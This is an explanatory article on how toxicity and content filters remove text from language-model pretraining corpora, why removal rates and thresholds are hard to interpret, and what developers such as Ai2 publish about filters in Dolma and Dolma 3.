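# Public records of toxicity and content filtering in AI training data

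## How a content filter works and what its threshold decides

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text, across a very large body of writing. Developers call this stage pretraining and the writing the pretraining corpus. Later training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Most of the pretraining corpus usually comes from the web, where a fair amount of writing is obscene, hateful or illegal, and many developers remove some of it before training begins. A content filter is a rule or classifier that removes text because of its content, rather than because it is duplicated or badly formatted.

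Developers vary widely in how much they publish about these filters. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) observe in *The FineWeb Datasets* that many treat their data preparation methods as trade secrets, including some who let anyone download the finished model. Outsiders who want to know what was left out of a model's training data, and whether the gap affects how the model treats people, therefore depend on what the developer chose to publish. Understanding those records takes some knowledge of how the filters work.

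### From a web snapshot to a corpus

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a foundation of the same name releases in dated snapshots. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes uncompressed. Large corpora combine many snapshots; FineWeb, an open corpus of English web text, draws on 96 snapshots.

The FineWeb pipeline first extracted the plain text of each web page, removing code and menus. It then dropped pages from adult sites using a list of web addresses. A small language classifier scored how likely each remaining document was to be English, and the pipeline kept those scoring 0.65 or above. It then applied quality rules based on a document's form. (A similar pipeline, *FLUX* (2026), rejects documents with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, or with over 30% duplicate lines.) These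 steps left roughly 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Deduplication compared short numerical fingerprints of documents and kept one from each cluster of near-copies, which reduced the dataset to 20 trillion tokens. Further rules about form reduced it to 15 trillion.

The address list is the only content filter in that sequence, and such filters can account for a very small share of the documents removed. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the counts for a fully open model, meaning one published with its training code and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data. The model's developers started with 252.6 billion documents. Address filters against spam and adult content removed 0.9% of them, while the rules on length removed 40.4%. After all the rules, 38.7 billion documents remained, and deduplication reduced these to 9.7 billion.

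The order of the steps affects these figures, since a page that a length rule has already removed cannot count towards a later filter's removal rate. Olmo 3's filters leave the same documents whatever their order, so its developers could safely run the slow language classifier near the end, where it removed 2.4% of documents. In FLUX, the language step came straight after the address filters and set aside 81% of tokens. The units differ too, so order does not explain the whole gap. Toxicity filters also run at different points. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists its classifier for sensitive content before deduplication, whereas *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi model, puts toxicity scoring after it. If an abusive page had a thousand copies, all of them would count towards the removal rate when filtering comes before deduplication, but only one would count when it comes after.

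### Address lists, word lists and classifiers

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts most toxicity filters into three families, which work by web address, by word list or by classifier. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, lists eight strategies, but the three families are enough to show how the mechanisms differ.

A blocklist removes a page based on its web address. FLUX looks up each site in a public catalogue of unwanted domains, then searches the address for bad words. Some words count only if they stand alone between hyphens or full stops, some count anywhere in the address, and some count only when two of them occur together. These checks take little compute because no program has to process the page's text. They work fairly well against pornographic sites but do little about an abusive comment under a newspaper article.

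A word blocklist filters documents by the words they contain. The makers of C4, a much-used web corpus, removed every page containing any entry from a public list of obscene words. The makers of ROOTS, another corpus, removed only documents with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. Neither rule accounts for context. Arnett and colleagues found the word "bitch" many times in a set of historical newspapers, and in every case it meant a dog or another animal.

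The FLUX paper reports trying the C4 word list and then dropping it because rejecting whole documents lost good text along with the bad. FLUX cleans individual lines instead. Its eleven listed line rules target things like cookie banners, menus and "read more" links, and none targets obscenity. The paper presents the change as an improvement in quality, but it also removed a content filter, which a reader would have to compare two tables to notice.

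### How a toxicity classifier learns

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely people are to find a text abusive, hateful or obscene. People label a sample of texts, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match their labels, so flaws in the labels carry over to the scores. The classifier then scores billions of documents that nobody has labelled.

The best-known example is Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, and found 29 that used it to filter training data. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for annotators require only one of these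 two conditions. The classifier therefore learned a broader definition of toxicity than the public one.

Newer classifiers often learn from labels that a language model assigned under human guidance. Arnett and colleagues had annotators score fifteen passages on a scale from 0 (a neutral mention of a stereotype or of violence) to 3 (open promotion of hatred or a call for violence). They used these scores to refine a prompt for the model Llama 3.1, which then labelled two million passages, and they trained their classifier on about 640,000 of those.

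*Apertus* (2025), on a fully open Swiss model, describes classifiers that learned mainly from the same labels, but the model's makers counted a passage as toxic if it scored above 0 on any of five dimensions, including violence. Arnett and colleagues had already noticed that Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any description of violent events. The Apertus classifiers therefore probably learned to mark some plain accounts of war or crime as toxic, which readers are unlikely to guess from the phrase "toxicity filtering" alone.

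### Fixed scores and percentile cuts

A classifier gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is removed. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this choice in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They took a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, scored it with Perspective, filtered it at five thresholds and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each result.

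| Threshold | Data removed | Average change in question answering, against no filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 5% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 14% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 24% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 39% | −2.7% |

Perspective's documentation recommended a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. A developer following that advice could remove anywhere from 5% to 39% of the corpus. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filtering at even lower thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Longpre and colleagues say that "toxic" in their work means only that a document triggers the classifier, since they had no independent measure of whether a document was toxic.

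A score of 0.7 also does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample that was half toxic and half not, which no real corpus resembles. It also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A threshold therefore means very little without the name and version of the classifier. It will soon be impossible to check what a Perspective threshold meant, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the end of the service.

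A developer can filter at a fixed score, like the default threshold of the toxicity classifier that comes with the open corpus Dolma, and the amount removed then depends on the text. With a percentile cut, the developer instead chooses what share of documents to remove, and that share determines the threshold. Apertus's developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. If 1% of the documents in one language were toxic and 20% in another, both would still lose 5%. Even with a perfect ranking, most of the documents removed from the first language would be harmless, and most of the toxic documents in the second would remain.

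There is still a decent argument for the percentile cut, because scores in different languages are often not comparable. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have removed the English and kept the Hindi, whereas a percentile cut within each language compares Hindi only with Hindi. However, the published figure of 5% then describes the developer's decision and doesn't measure how toxic the corpus was.

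### Documents, sentences and tokens

A removal rate is the share of a corpus that a filter takes out, and the share depends on what one counts. FLUX's rule against very short documents removed about 9 million of them, which came to 0.11% of all tokens. Its rule against very long documents removed only 5,969, and these came to 0.42%. Both are quality rules, but the arithmetic is the same for any filter:

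token removal rate = document removal rate × (average length of removed documents ÷ average length of all documents)

The correction can be large for toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average. If a filter removed 4% of documents and they were that long, it would remove 10% of the tokens.

Sentence rates are harder to convert into the share of data removed. If a classifier flags 1% of sentences in documents of 40 sentences each, deleting only the flagged sentences removes 1% of the data. Deleting every document that contains a flagged sentence would remove about 33% if the flags fell at random (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and as little as 1% if they all fell in the same few documents. Toxic sentences presumably cluster, so the real figure would lie between the two, but nobody can calculate it from the sentence rate alone. Even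 a "document" score may cover only part of the document. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input.

Published figures are hard to compare even when they use the same tool and threshold, as these three do with a Perspective score of 0.5. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data are toxic. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports replacing 4.14% of another corpus, in samples of 2,000 tokens. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4. These figures don't show that C4 is nearly six times as toxic as the other corpora, because the unit of scoring and quite possibly the version of the classifier also differ.

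### What a removal rate leaves open

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 sentences, of which 10,000 (1%) are toxic. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | In the corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 57,500 | 942,500 |

The filter removes 57,500 sentences, but only 8,000 of them, about 14%, are toxic. The share is this low because harmless sentences outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of the harmless ones removes more sentences than correctly flagging most of the toxic ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless sentences, 62% of the removed sentences would be toxic.

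In general, let *p* be the toxic share of the corpus, *s* the share of toxic text that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless text that it wrongly flags. The removal rate is then

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The removal rate *r* depends on three unknowns, so publishing *r* alone does not show what the filter removed. The 5.75% in the example would also result from a perfect classifier and a corpus in which 5.75% of sentences were toxic. Someone has to look at a sample of the removed text to learn what the filter removed, and at a sample of the kept text to learn what it missed.

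An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one kind of text. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless sentences are in a minority dialect and the classifier wrongly flags 6,000 of them. If it flags just under 4.5% of the other harmless sentences, every total in the table stays the same and the removal rate is still 5.75%, even though the corpus has lost 30% of its harmless sentences in that dialect.

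### Why a filter may shape values

A value-shaping filter is a content filter whose removals may change which people, opinions or moral attitudes a model learns about and how it treats them. The existence of such filters is a hypothesis. Hartmann and colleagues support it by arguing that a model cannot learn from text that a classifier has wrongly removed, so a tool that over-flags a community's speech leaves the model worse at understanding that community and the values its language carries. The premise has support. For instance, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) that filters affect different groups unevenly. It is much less certain that the missing text changes a model's values. Longpre and colleagues did find that models trained on heavily filtered text produced less toxic language and were also worse at recognising it, so filtering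 can change behaviour, at least in small models. But recognising an insult is a skill and not obviously a value, enough writing by or about a group may remain after filtering, and post-training may override any effect of the missing text. A direct test would train two models that differ only in the filter and compare how they treat the people whose writing it removed.

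## What to record about a filter: datasheets, data cards and transparency indicators

Hardly anyone outside a developer can train two models to learn what one filter did, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the filter record, which is everything the developer has published about that filter. The established documentation standards cover whole datasets, and filtering is only one of their many topics. An author can answer every question truthfully and still leave out the threshold, the removal rate and whose writing the filter removed.

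### Three templates

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that describes its behavior and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for training data. A dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions about how they made it and what it is for, and publish the answers with the data. Gebru and colleagues tested drafts with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers moved them into the sections on the relevant stages of the work.

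Data statements date from the same year. Bender and Friedman designed them, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, to tell readers whose language a collection of speech or writing contains. Their template covers speakers and annotators in detail, but the first version had no section on cleaning or filtering. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) added such a section by the third version, which they set out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*.

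A data card is a structured summary of a dataset for a wider audience, including reviewers who may never open the dataset itself. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a template with 31 themes in *Data Cards*. They developed it while helping 12 teams at a large technology company write 22 cards.

### Would the author have to state the threshold?

The datasheet question closest to filtering is "Was any preprocessing/cleaning/labeling of the data done", with removal of instances as one of the examples, followed by a request for a description. A dataset's creators could truthfully answer "We removed toxic documents with a classifier" without giving the classifier's threshold.

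Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the cleaning software is available and, if so, where to find it. The code is more useful than the description because a reader can often find the threshold in it. It helps less if the developer scored each document with an outside service such as Perspective API, because the code would then include the threshold but not the classifier that produced the scores.

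Data cards have a theme for "inclusion, exclusion, filtering criteria". A classifier's threshold would fit there, but so would a statement as vague as "we excluded hateful content". The 2024 guide to data statements comes closest to asking for the threshold. In it, McMillan-Major and Bender ask for the reasons behind each filter and recommend an ordered list of steps, technical detail about the filters and, where possible, the version of each tool. An author who followed this advice closely would probably mention the threshold. However, the guide doesn't name it, and one of its two examples of technical detail, "specific search terms", suits a word list better than a classifier.

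Pushkarna and colleagues offer a useful way to think about such gaps by dividing questions into three levels of detail, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For a toxicity filter, a telescope question would be whether the developer used one at all, a periscope question what threshold it had, and a microscope question why the developer chose that threshold. The teams found microscope questions the hardest to answer because people had to put implicit knowledge into words, but the answers helped readers judge the risks of using a dataset.

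### How much text did the filter remove?

None of the three templates has a question about the removal rate. Gebru and colleagues ask how many instances the finished dataset contains and whether it is a sample from a larger set. If the sample is unrepresentative, the developer should explain why, for example because some instances were withheld. A reader might therefore learn that the developer removed something, but not how much.

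The removal rate can also be estimated indirectly. The datasheet includes the question "Was the 'raw' data saved in addition to the preprocessed/cleaned/labeled data", with a request for a link. Someone who has the raw data and the software can rerun the filter on a random sample and count what it removes. A sample of 100,000 documents is enough to estimate a removal rate of 5% to within about 0.14 percentage points. For corpora built from Common Crawl, the raw pages are already public, so what's missing is more likely to be the classifier or the exact sequence of earlier steps.

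Gebru and colleagues ask whether the raw data was saved because someone may later want it for a new purpose, not to help auditors, and they say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Their question about information missing from individual instances carries the note "This does not include intentionally removed information". If a filter deletes abusive sentences and keeps the rest of each document, whoever fills in the datasheet can therefore skip that question and describe the filter only under cleaning.

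### Whose text did it remove?

Datasheets do better here. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the way the creators collected or cleaned the data could lead to unfair treatment of groups, such as stereotyping or worse service. This is close to the concern about value-shaping filters. An author who had found that a filter removed far more text by one group than by another would have to report it. But an author who had never checked could truthfully answer that they knew of no such problem.

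Data statements have the most detail about people, including their age, gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic status. But they describe the people whose language is in the finished dataset, so a reader would need one statement from before the filtering and another from after it to see what a filter did. Bender and Friedman acknowledge that precise demographic information may not exist for web text, and McMillan-Major and Bender advise against guessing it with tools that, for example, infer gender from names. The practical substitutes for a web corpus are the source and language of each document, but they are crude because a forum's address doesn't identify who wrote the posts.

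The annotators matter too, because a toxicity classifier learns from their judgements. Bender and Friedman include a sample data statement for about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. The researchers who collected the tweets searched for contentious terms, some of them from members of feminist Facebook groups. They chose expert annotators partly for their views on feminism. These details help a reader judge how a classifier trained on those labels might be biased.

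However, that statement accompanies the tweets. If another developer trained a classifier on them and used it to filter a pretraining corpus, the corpus's documentation might never mention the annotators. The 2024 guide includes a question about the people behind automatically produced annotations, which would cover a corpus that included a toxicity score for every document. But if the developer deleted the high-scoring documents and discarded the scores, the corpus would arguably have no annotations left to describe.

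### How fully authors complete the templates

Dataset authors often skip the relevant parts of the documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared how complete each section of the documentation was for public datasets. The section on uses was the most complete, followed by motivation. The sections on collection and data processing were the least complete and were often empty. Model documentation has similar weaknesses. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, cite a long-term study by Pepe and colleagues (2026) that found persistent gaps in what developers write about datasets and bias. One exception is the open corpus Dolma, which has a completed datasheet.

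A completed form can also be wrong. Pushkarna and colleagues observed that teams liked to start from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. This saved time, but it produced identical and inaccurate answers, and errors in the original spread to the copies. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure. For a filter, "N/A" could mean that the developer did not filter, filtered but never measured the result, or measured it and would rather not publish, which are very different situations for an auditor. McMillan-Major and Bender advise stating when information is unknown, which would remove much of the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

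### The indicators in the transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies instead of datasets. Each of its 100 indicators gives a company one point or none for disclosing something about how it builds, releases or monitors its main model. Three indicators concern data processing.

| Indicator | Question |
|---|---|
| Data processing methods | Which methods does the developer use to turn the data it acquired into the data it trains the model on? |
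| Data processing purpose | What is the main aim of each of those methods? |
| Data processing techniques | In each case, "how does the developer implement the method?" |

Under the scoring notes, which Islam and Zaman reprint, a company must disclose all its methods to earn the point for methods. For all three indicators, the notes define processing as anything that "substantively changes the content of the data", so removing toxic documents surely counts, but compressing files does not.

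Neither the questions nor the notes mention a threshold or a removal rate. The question about techniques might draw out a threshold, and a strict scorer could perhaps refuse the point without one. But a company that named its classifier and said it had removed the high-scoring documents would also have described an implementation. (Even so, among the 41 model entries that Islam and Zaman audited, fewer earned this point than either of the other two.)

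The omission is a little surprising because other indicators in the index require numbers. Companies must report the size of their training data to one significant figure, and the share of each language that makes up at least 1% of the text to two significant figures. The reported size excludes data that the company acquired but did not use, so it doesn't show how much the company removed. Even if companies also reported how much data they acquired, the difference would combine the data removed by deduplication, quality rules and content filters.

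### A minimal filter record

These gaps suggest a short list of what a filter record should contain. Suppose a developer uses a classifier called ToxScan to filter 100 million English and Spanish documents from general web pages and discussion forums. ToxScan and all the figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make the finished model less likely to write abuse | Decide which removals were mistakes |
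| Tool and version | ToxScan 2.1, applied to the first 512 tokens of each document | Score other texts in the same way |
| Label source | Sixty annotators in the United States labelled 40,000 English passages; a program translated these into Spanish | Look for the cause of errors in the labels |
| Threshold and reason | 0.8, because a small test model answered fewer questions correctly when the threshold was 0.6 | Test borderline texts, or judge the trade-off |
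| Order in the pipeline | After deduplication and before the quality rules | Compare the removal rate with another corpus's |
| Removal rate | 5.3% of documents and 8% of tokens, with a breakdown by source and language | See which kinds of text lost the most |
| Measured errors | Missed 20% of toxic English documents and 60% of toxic Spanish ones; removed 2% of harmless documents in each language | Estimate how much toxic text remains |
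| Removed text | The developer stores it and gives researchers a random sample of 10,000 documents | Read what the filter removed |

The error figures depend on the filter's purpose. Removing a newspaper report of a massacre would be a mistake given the purpose above, but correct if the developer wanted to keep graphic violence out of a product for children.

The order of filtering and deduplication matters when comparing two corpora. Suppose another developer ran ToxScan 2.1 at the same threshold but before deduplication, and removed 9% of documents. A reader who didn't know the order might conclude that the second corpus came from a more toxic part of the web, when it may only have contained more duplicates.

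### Reading the fields together

The breakdown of the removal rate looks like this:

| Source and language | Documents before filtering | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, English | 55 million | 2.03 million | 3.7% |
| Forums, English | 15 million | 2.10 million | 14.0% |
| Web pages, Spanish | 25 million | 0.72 million | 2.9% |
| Forums, Spanish | 5 million | 0.45 million | 9.0% |
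| All | 100 million | 5.30 million | 5.3% |

The filter's overall removal rate is 5.3%, but it removes about one in seven English forum posts. Many people write informally and in dialect on forums, so an auditor would probably want to check those posts first.

The filter also removed 5.9% of all English documents and only 3.9% of the Spanish ones. The obvious reading is that the Spanish text was cleaner to begin with, but the error figures show that it was not. Rearranging the earlier formula for the removal rate *r* gives *p*, the share of documents that were toxic before filtering:

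*p* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

As before, *s* is the share of toxic text that the filter catches and *f* is the share of harmless text that it wrongly flags. For English, *p* = (0.059 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05. For Spanish, *p* = (0.039 − 0.02) ÷ (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.05. In both languages, 5% of documents were toxic before filtering, but the classifier missed more of the toxic ones in Spanish. After filtering, about 1% of the remaining English documents are toxic, against 3% of the Spanish ones. The label source may explain the difference, since the classifier learned Spanish insults from machine translations of American ones.

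A calculation like this depends on the test used to measure the error rates, so the record should state how many documents were in the test. If the developer tried the filter on 5,000 harmless Spanish documents and it wrongly removed 100, the 2% error rate is fairly reliable. If it removed 10 out of 500, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%, and the toxic share of the Spanish text could then be between under 1% and about 7%. The test documents also need to resemble the corpus, which is harder to establish.

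Source and language still don't show whether the filter treats particular groups of people differently, so a developer has to test for that directly. Suppose the developer collects 300 harmless documents about gay and transgender people, and ToxScan removes 36 of them. That is 12%, six times the rate for harmless text in general. By recording this figure, the developer could properly answer the datasheet question about unfair treatment, and researchers would know which behaviour to test in the finished model.

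Outsiders can use the removed text to check the developer's figures. According to the record, the filter removed 3.4 million toxic documents and 1.9 million harmless ones, so about 36% of a random sample of removed documents should be harmless. If researchers judged 60% of the sample harmless, either the error rates would be wrong or the researchers and the developer would disagree about what counts as toxic. A list of the removed web addresses would be better, because researchers could draw their own sample instead of trusting the developer's. Some material, such as sexual images or descriptions of real children, may be illegal to keep or share. In those cases, a count and a legal explanation will have to be enough.

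The record also needs a date and the name of the corpus version. Islam and Zaman recommend that each new model release identify which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. A developer who moves from ToxScan 2.1 to 3.0 without updating the record has published a wrong threshold, even if the number is still 0.8, because the two versions may score the same text differently.

### What the record would cost

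Developers have reasons to resist publishing these records. Gebru and colleagues concede that documentation always takes time, and that it can create legal risks or accidentally reveal proprietary information. Wan and colleagues report that Google has given the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text for a model to learn from, as a reason for not disclosing more about its training data. That objection has some force for the filtering tool and its threshold, because anyone who had both could rewrite an abusive page until it scored just below the threshold. It has much less force for removal rates and error rates, which would help an attacker very little.

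Some fields also take more work to fill in than others. The developer must already know the threshold and the order of the steps to run the filter, and can count documents before and after it with almost no extra work. Measuring errors takes more work because people have to read and label text in every language. The developer may be unable to give the label source if the classifier came from a company that never published it, but can at least write "unknown" so that readers don't mistake the gap for an oversight.

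## What open datasets publish about their filters

Some developers already publish most of the fields in that record. They also publish the data, so readers can check a description by rerunning the filter. Dolma, an open corpus with a completed datasheet, has one of the most detailed records of a toxicity filter, although parts of it contradict each other.

### Dolma's two classifiers

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) describes an English corpus of three trillion tokens that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built to train its OLMo models. About four fifths of the tokens come from web pages, mostly from 25 Common Crawl snapshots. The rest come from code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia.

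To find toxic text, the researchers trained two classifiers with fastText, a tool for building small, fast text classifiers. The labels came from the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset of 2017, a collection of forum comments with up to six tags each: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate. The two classifiers learned different things from the same comments:

| Tags on the comment | "Hate" classifier | "NSFW" classifier |
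|---|---|---|
| None | Harmless | Harmless |
| Obscene only | Harmless | NSFW |
| Insult only | Hate | Harmless |
| Insult and obscene | Hate | NSFW |

The classifiers' names are a little misleading. The "hate" classifier was trained on every kind of insult and threat, not only attacks on ethnic or religious groups. Soldaini and colleagues warn that the NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier catches only toxic text about sexual or obscene topics. Sexual writing that isn't abusive should mostly pass.

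The pipeline splits each web page into sentences, scores every sentence with both classifiers and deletes those that score 0.4 or more on either. It does this after removing duplicate pages and applying the quality rules, but before removing repeated paragraphs. In the January 2024 version of the paper, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues add that they always remove just the flagged sentence, not the whole document. A long article that quotes one slur therefore loses a sentence. A forum argument may lose an insult but keep the reply, so a model is trained on the objection without the remark that provoked it.

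For Reddit, the researchers used the same classifiers and excluded 26,123 forums. They compiled the list from several sources that track banned forums, and added any forum where more than 10% of posts had an NSFW tag. They also dropped posts that moderators had removed or that users had marked as "over 18" when posting. Comments needed at least three votes, partly because low-scoring comments are more likely to lead to emotionally charged arguments. The paper classes the voting rule as a quality filter, although avoiding such arguments is a reason about content.

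Excluding a whole forum also removes all its harmless posts. For example, the 10% rule could exclude a support group whose members tag frank posts as a courtesy. Ai2 published the list, so anyone can check for such cases, but the paper doesn't give the share of posts that the rule removed. The steps listed for papers, books and Wikipedia include no toxicity filter. Most of the books date from before 1927, and whatever they contain about race or empire presumably remains in the dataset.

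### Why Dolma's makers chose the looser threshold

Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for each classifier. They filtered web text at each threshold and trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of each filtered version.

| Classifier | Looser threshold | Text removed | Stricter threshold | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.4 | 7.3% | 0.0004 | 34.9% |
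| NSFW | 0.4 | 5.5% | 0.00017 | 29.1% |

The later version of the paper merges these figures into two ranges, 5.5–7.3% and 29.1–34.9%, and gives 0.0004 as the only stricter threshold. Readers could easily mistake each range for the uncertainty in a single measurement. The January version has the separate figures and the unit, which is characters of text and not sentences. (A footnote there calls the stricter figures shares of tokens.)

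A threshold can be as low as 0.0004 because the classifiers score most sentences very close to 0 or very close to 1. The stricter thresholds fall inside the lower cluster, so they remove many sentences that the classifiers scored as almost certainly harmless. For the same reason, Soldaini and colleagues expect any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 to have similar results. With Perspective API, by contrast, each lower threshold removed much more of C4. A reader therefore learns little from a threshold of 0.4 without knowing how the scores are distributed.

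The stricter filter generally gave better results on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description, and in predicting ordinary web text. The comparison did not measure how much toxic language the models produced. The closest thing to a test of values is an appendix that plots how well each model predicts text from particular communities, including the far-right network Gab, a set of "manosphere" forums and tweets labelled as African American English. Poor prediction of a community's writing would suggest that a model has learned less about that community, but not that it would treat its members worse.

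The benchmark result also seems to conflict with that of Longpre and colleagues, whose models answered questions less well as toxicity filtering became stricter. However, Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents from a corpus that other rules had already cleaned, while Soldaini and colleagues removed sentences from much rawer text. At a threshold of 0.0004, much of what the latter filter removed may have been junk that the classifier flagged only because it was unusual. If so, the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of removing toxic text.

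Soldaini and colleagues still chose the looser thresholds because they were aiming for two to three trillion tokens and had downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as they expected to need. To their surprise, the filters removed mostly different text, so the losses added up. In the January version, the correlations between the hate classifier's flags and those of the other filters all lie between about −0.09 and 0.05.

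The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much text stricter filtering would have removed from Dolma. With the stricter hate filter, the pipeline would have kept 65.1% of the text instead of 92.7%. That would have cut Dolma's 2.48 trillion web tokens to about 1.7 trillion and the whole corpus to about 2.3 trillion, still within the target range. If the two classifiers flagged text independently of each other, making both stricter would have left about 1.3 trillion web tokens and a corpus of about 1.9 trillion, just below the range.

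In the January version, the developers say they tuned the threshold by reading flagged sentences from one snapshot, and they give the risk of removing harmless text at lower thresholds as a reason for staying at 0.4. The two explanations are compatible, but read alone, the later version suggests that the developers wanted a stricter filter and couldn't use one, while the earlier version suggests they thought a stricter filter would make too many mistakes.

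### Where Dolma's record disagrees with itself

Dolma's datasheet reports that sentences scoring above 0.4 made up 1.01% of the data, but the main text of the same paper gives 5.5% and 7.3% for the same threshold. The datasheet mentions one classifier instead of two and doesn't define "data", and the experiment may have used a different sample, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Applied to Dolma's web text, the two sets of figures differ by more than 100 billion tokens. An author could cite the paper for any of the three numbers as Dolma's removal rate.

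The datasheet is also inconsistent about what the filter removed. The preprocessing section describes deleting toxic sentences, but the sensitive content section describes removing documents that contain such sentences, which could remove far more text. The January version supports the first account, and readers can check the code to settle the question.

The datasheet's answer about unfair disadvantage to social groups is also incomplete. The researchers say that Dolma may underrepresent some online communities and that its Wikipedia articles may lean towards the global north. They don't mention the toxicity filter in that answer, although they acknowledge in a footnote elsewhere that such filters have discriminated against minority groups. They tested their own classifier on Reddit comments from different countries and found that the share it marked as toxic differed by less than 5% between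 any two countries.

Dolma's record includes most of what the minimal record requires: the purpose, tools, label source, thresholds with reasons and order of steps. It gives more removal rates than the minimal record needs, but no error rates. The researchers describe balancing precision (the share of flagged sentences that are toxic) against recall (the share of toxic sentences that get flagged) but give no figures for either.

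Researchers can still recover much of the removed text. Ai2 doesn't offer the raw web pages for download, but it identifies each web document by its address, and Common Crawl still holds the originals. A researcher can compare a page in Dolma with its original to find the missing sentences. Some will be missing for other reasons, such as the removal of repeated paragraphs, so the researcher would then run the two published classifiers on them to see which ones the toxicity filter removed. This works because the filter leaves the rest of the document in place. To recover pages that were removed entirely, a researcher would have to rerun the pipeline, whose code is public.

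### From Dolma to Dolma 3

Soldaini and colleagues wrote that future versions of Dolma would start with more web text and use stricter thresholds. Later models were trained on more web text, but their toxicity filtering became less strict.

The change began with OLMo 2. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, OLMo 2 took its web pages from a different open corpus, DCLM. It took only scientific papers, mathematics and encyclopedia articles from Dolma. It therefore no longer used Dolma's filtered web text or the sentence-level toxicity filter applied to that text.

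For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 processed 104 Common Crawl snapshots itself, closely following DCLM's method, and called the result Dolma 3. The listed steps for web pages include no toxicity classifier. The only filter aimed at obscene material removes pages whose web addresses contain banned words or parts of words, using lists from FineWeb and another web corpus, RefinedWeb. A reader of only the 2024 paper would have expected a stricter filter than Dolma's.

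Dolma 3 divides its web text into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", using a classifier tested on 20,000 labelled documents. The classifier was right 89% of the time when it applied the adult label, but it found only 57.5% of the adult pages. Removing that topic from the corpus would therefore leave more than 40% of the adult pages in place under other labels.

Within each topic, another classifier scored every page for quality. The developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. They set each topic's share of the final mixture by training many tiny models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on benchmarks. The web pool held 9.67 billion documents before this stage, and the final mixture has no more than 3.15 billion. This stage therefore removed at least two thirds of the documents that had passed every earlier filter,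 compared with 0.9% at the address filter.

It is hard to say whether this stage counts as a content filter, because it was meant to raise benchmark scores but selected pages by subject and style. The quality classifier favoured text that resembles chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. Abusive rants resemble neither, so the classifier probably gave most of them low scores. It may well have removed more toxic text than Dolma's toxicity filter did. It may also have removed a lot of harmless writing in dialect or slang, and neither effect appears in a count of "toxic" documents. Soldaini and colleagues had called the criteria behind quality filters "inherently ideological".

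Ai2 published the corpus from both before and after the mixing, so outsiders can compare the two to see which pages dropped out. *Dolma 3 Pool* contains the nine trillion tokens as they stood before upsampling and mixing, and the mixture that trained the models is a separate download. The pool keeps the pages with the adult label in their own files. It doesn't include the pages that the address filter removed, and recovering those would require going back to Common Crawl and applying the word lists again.

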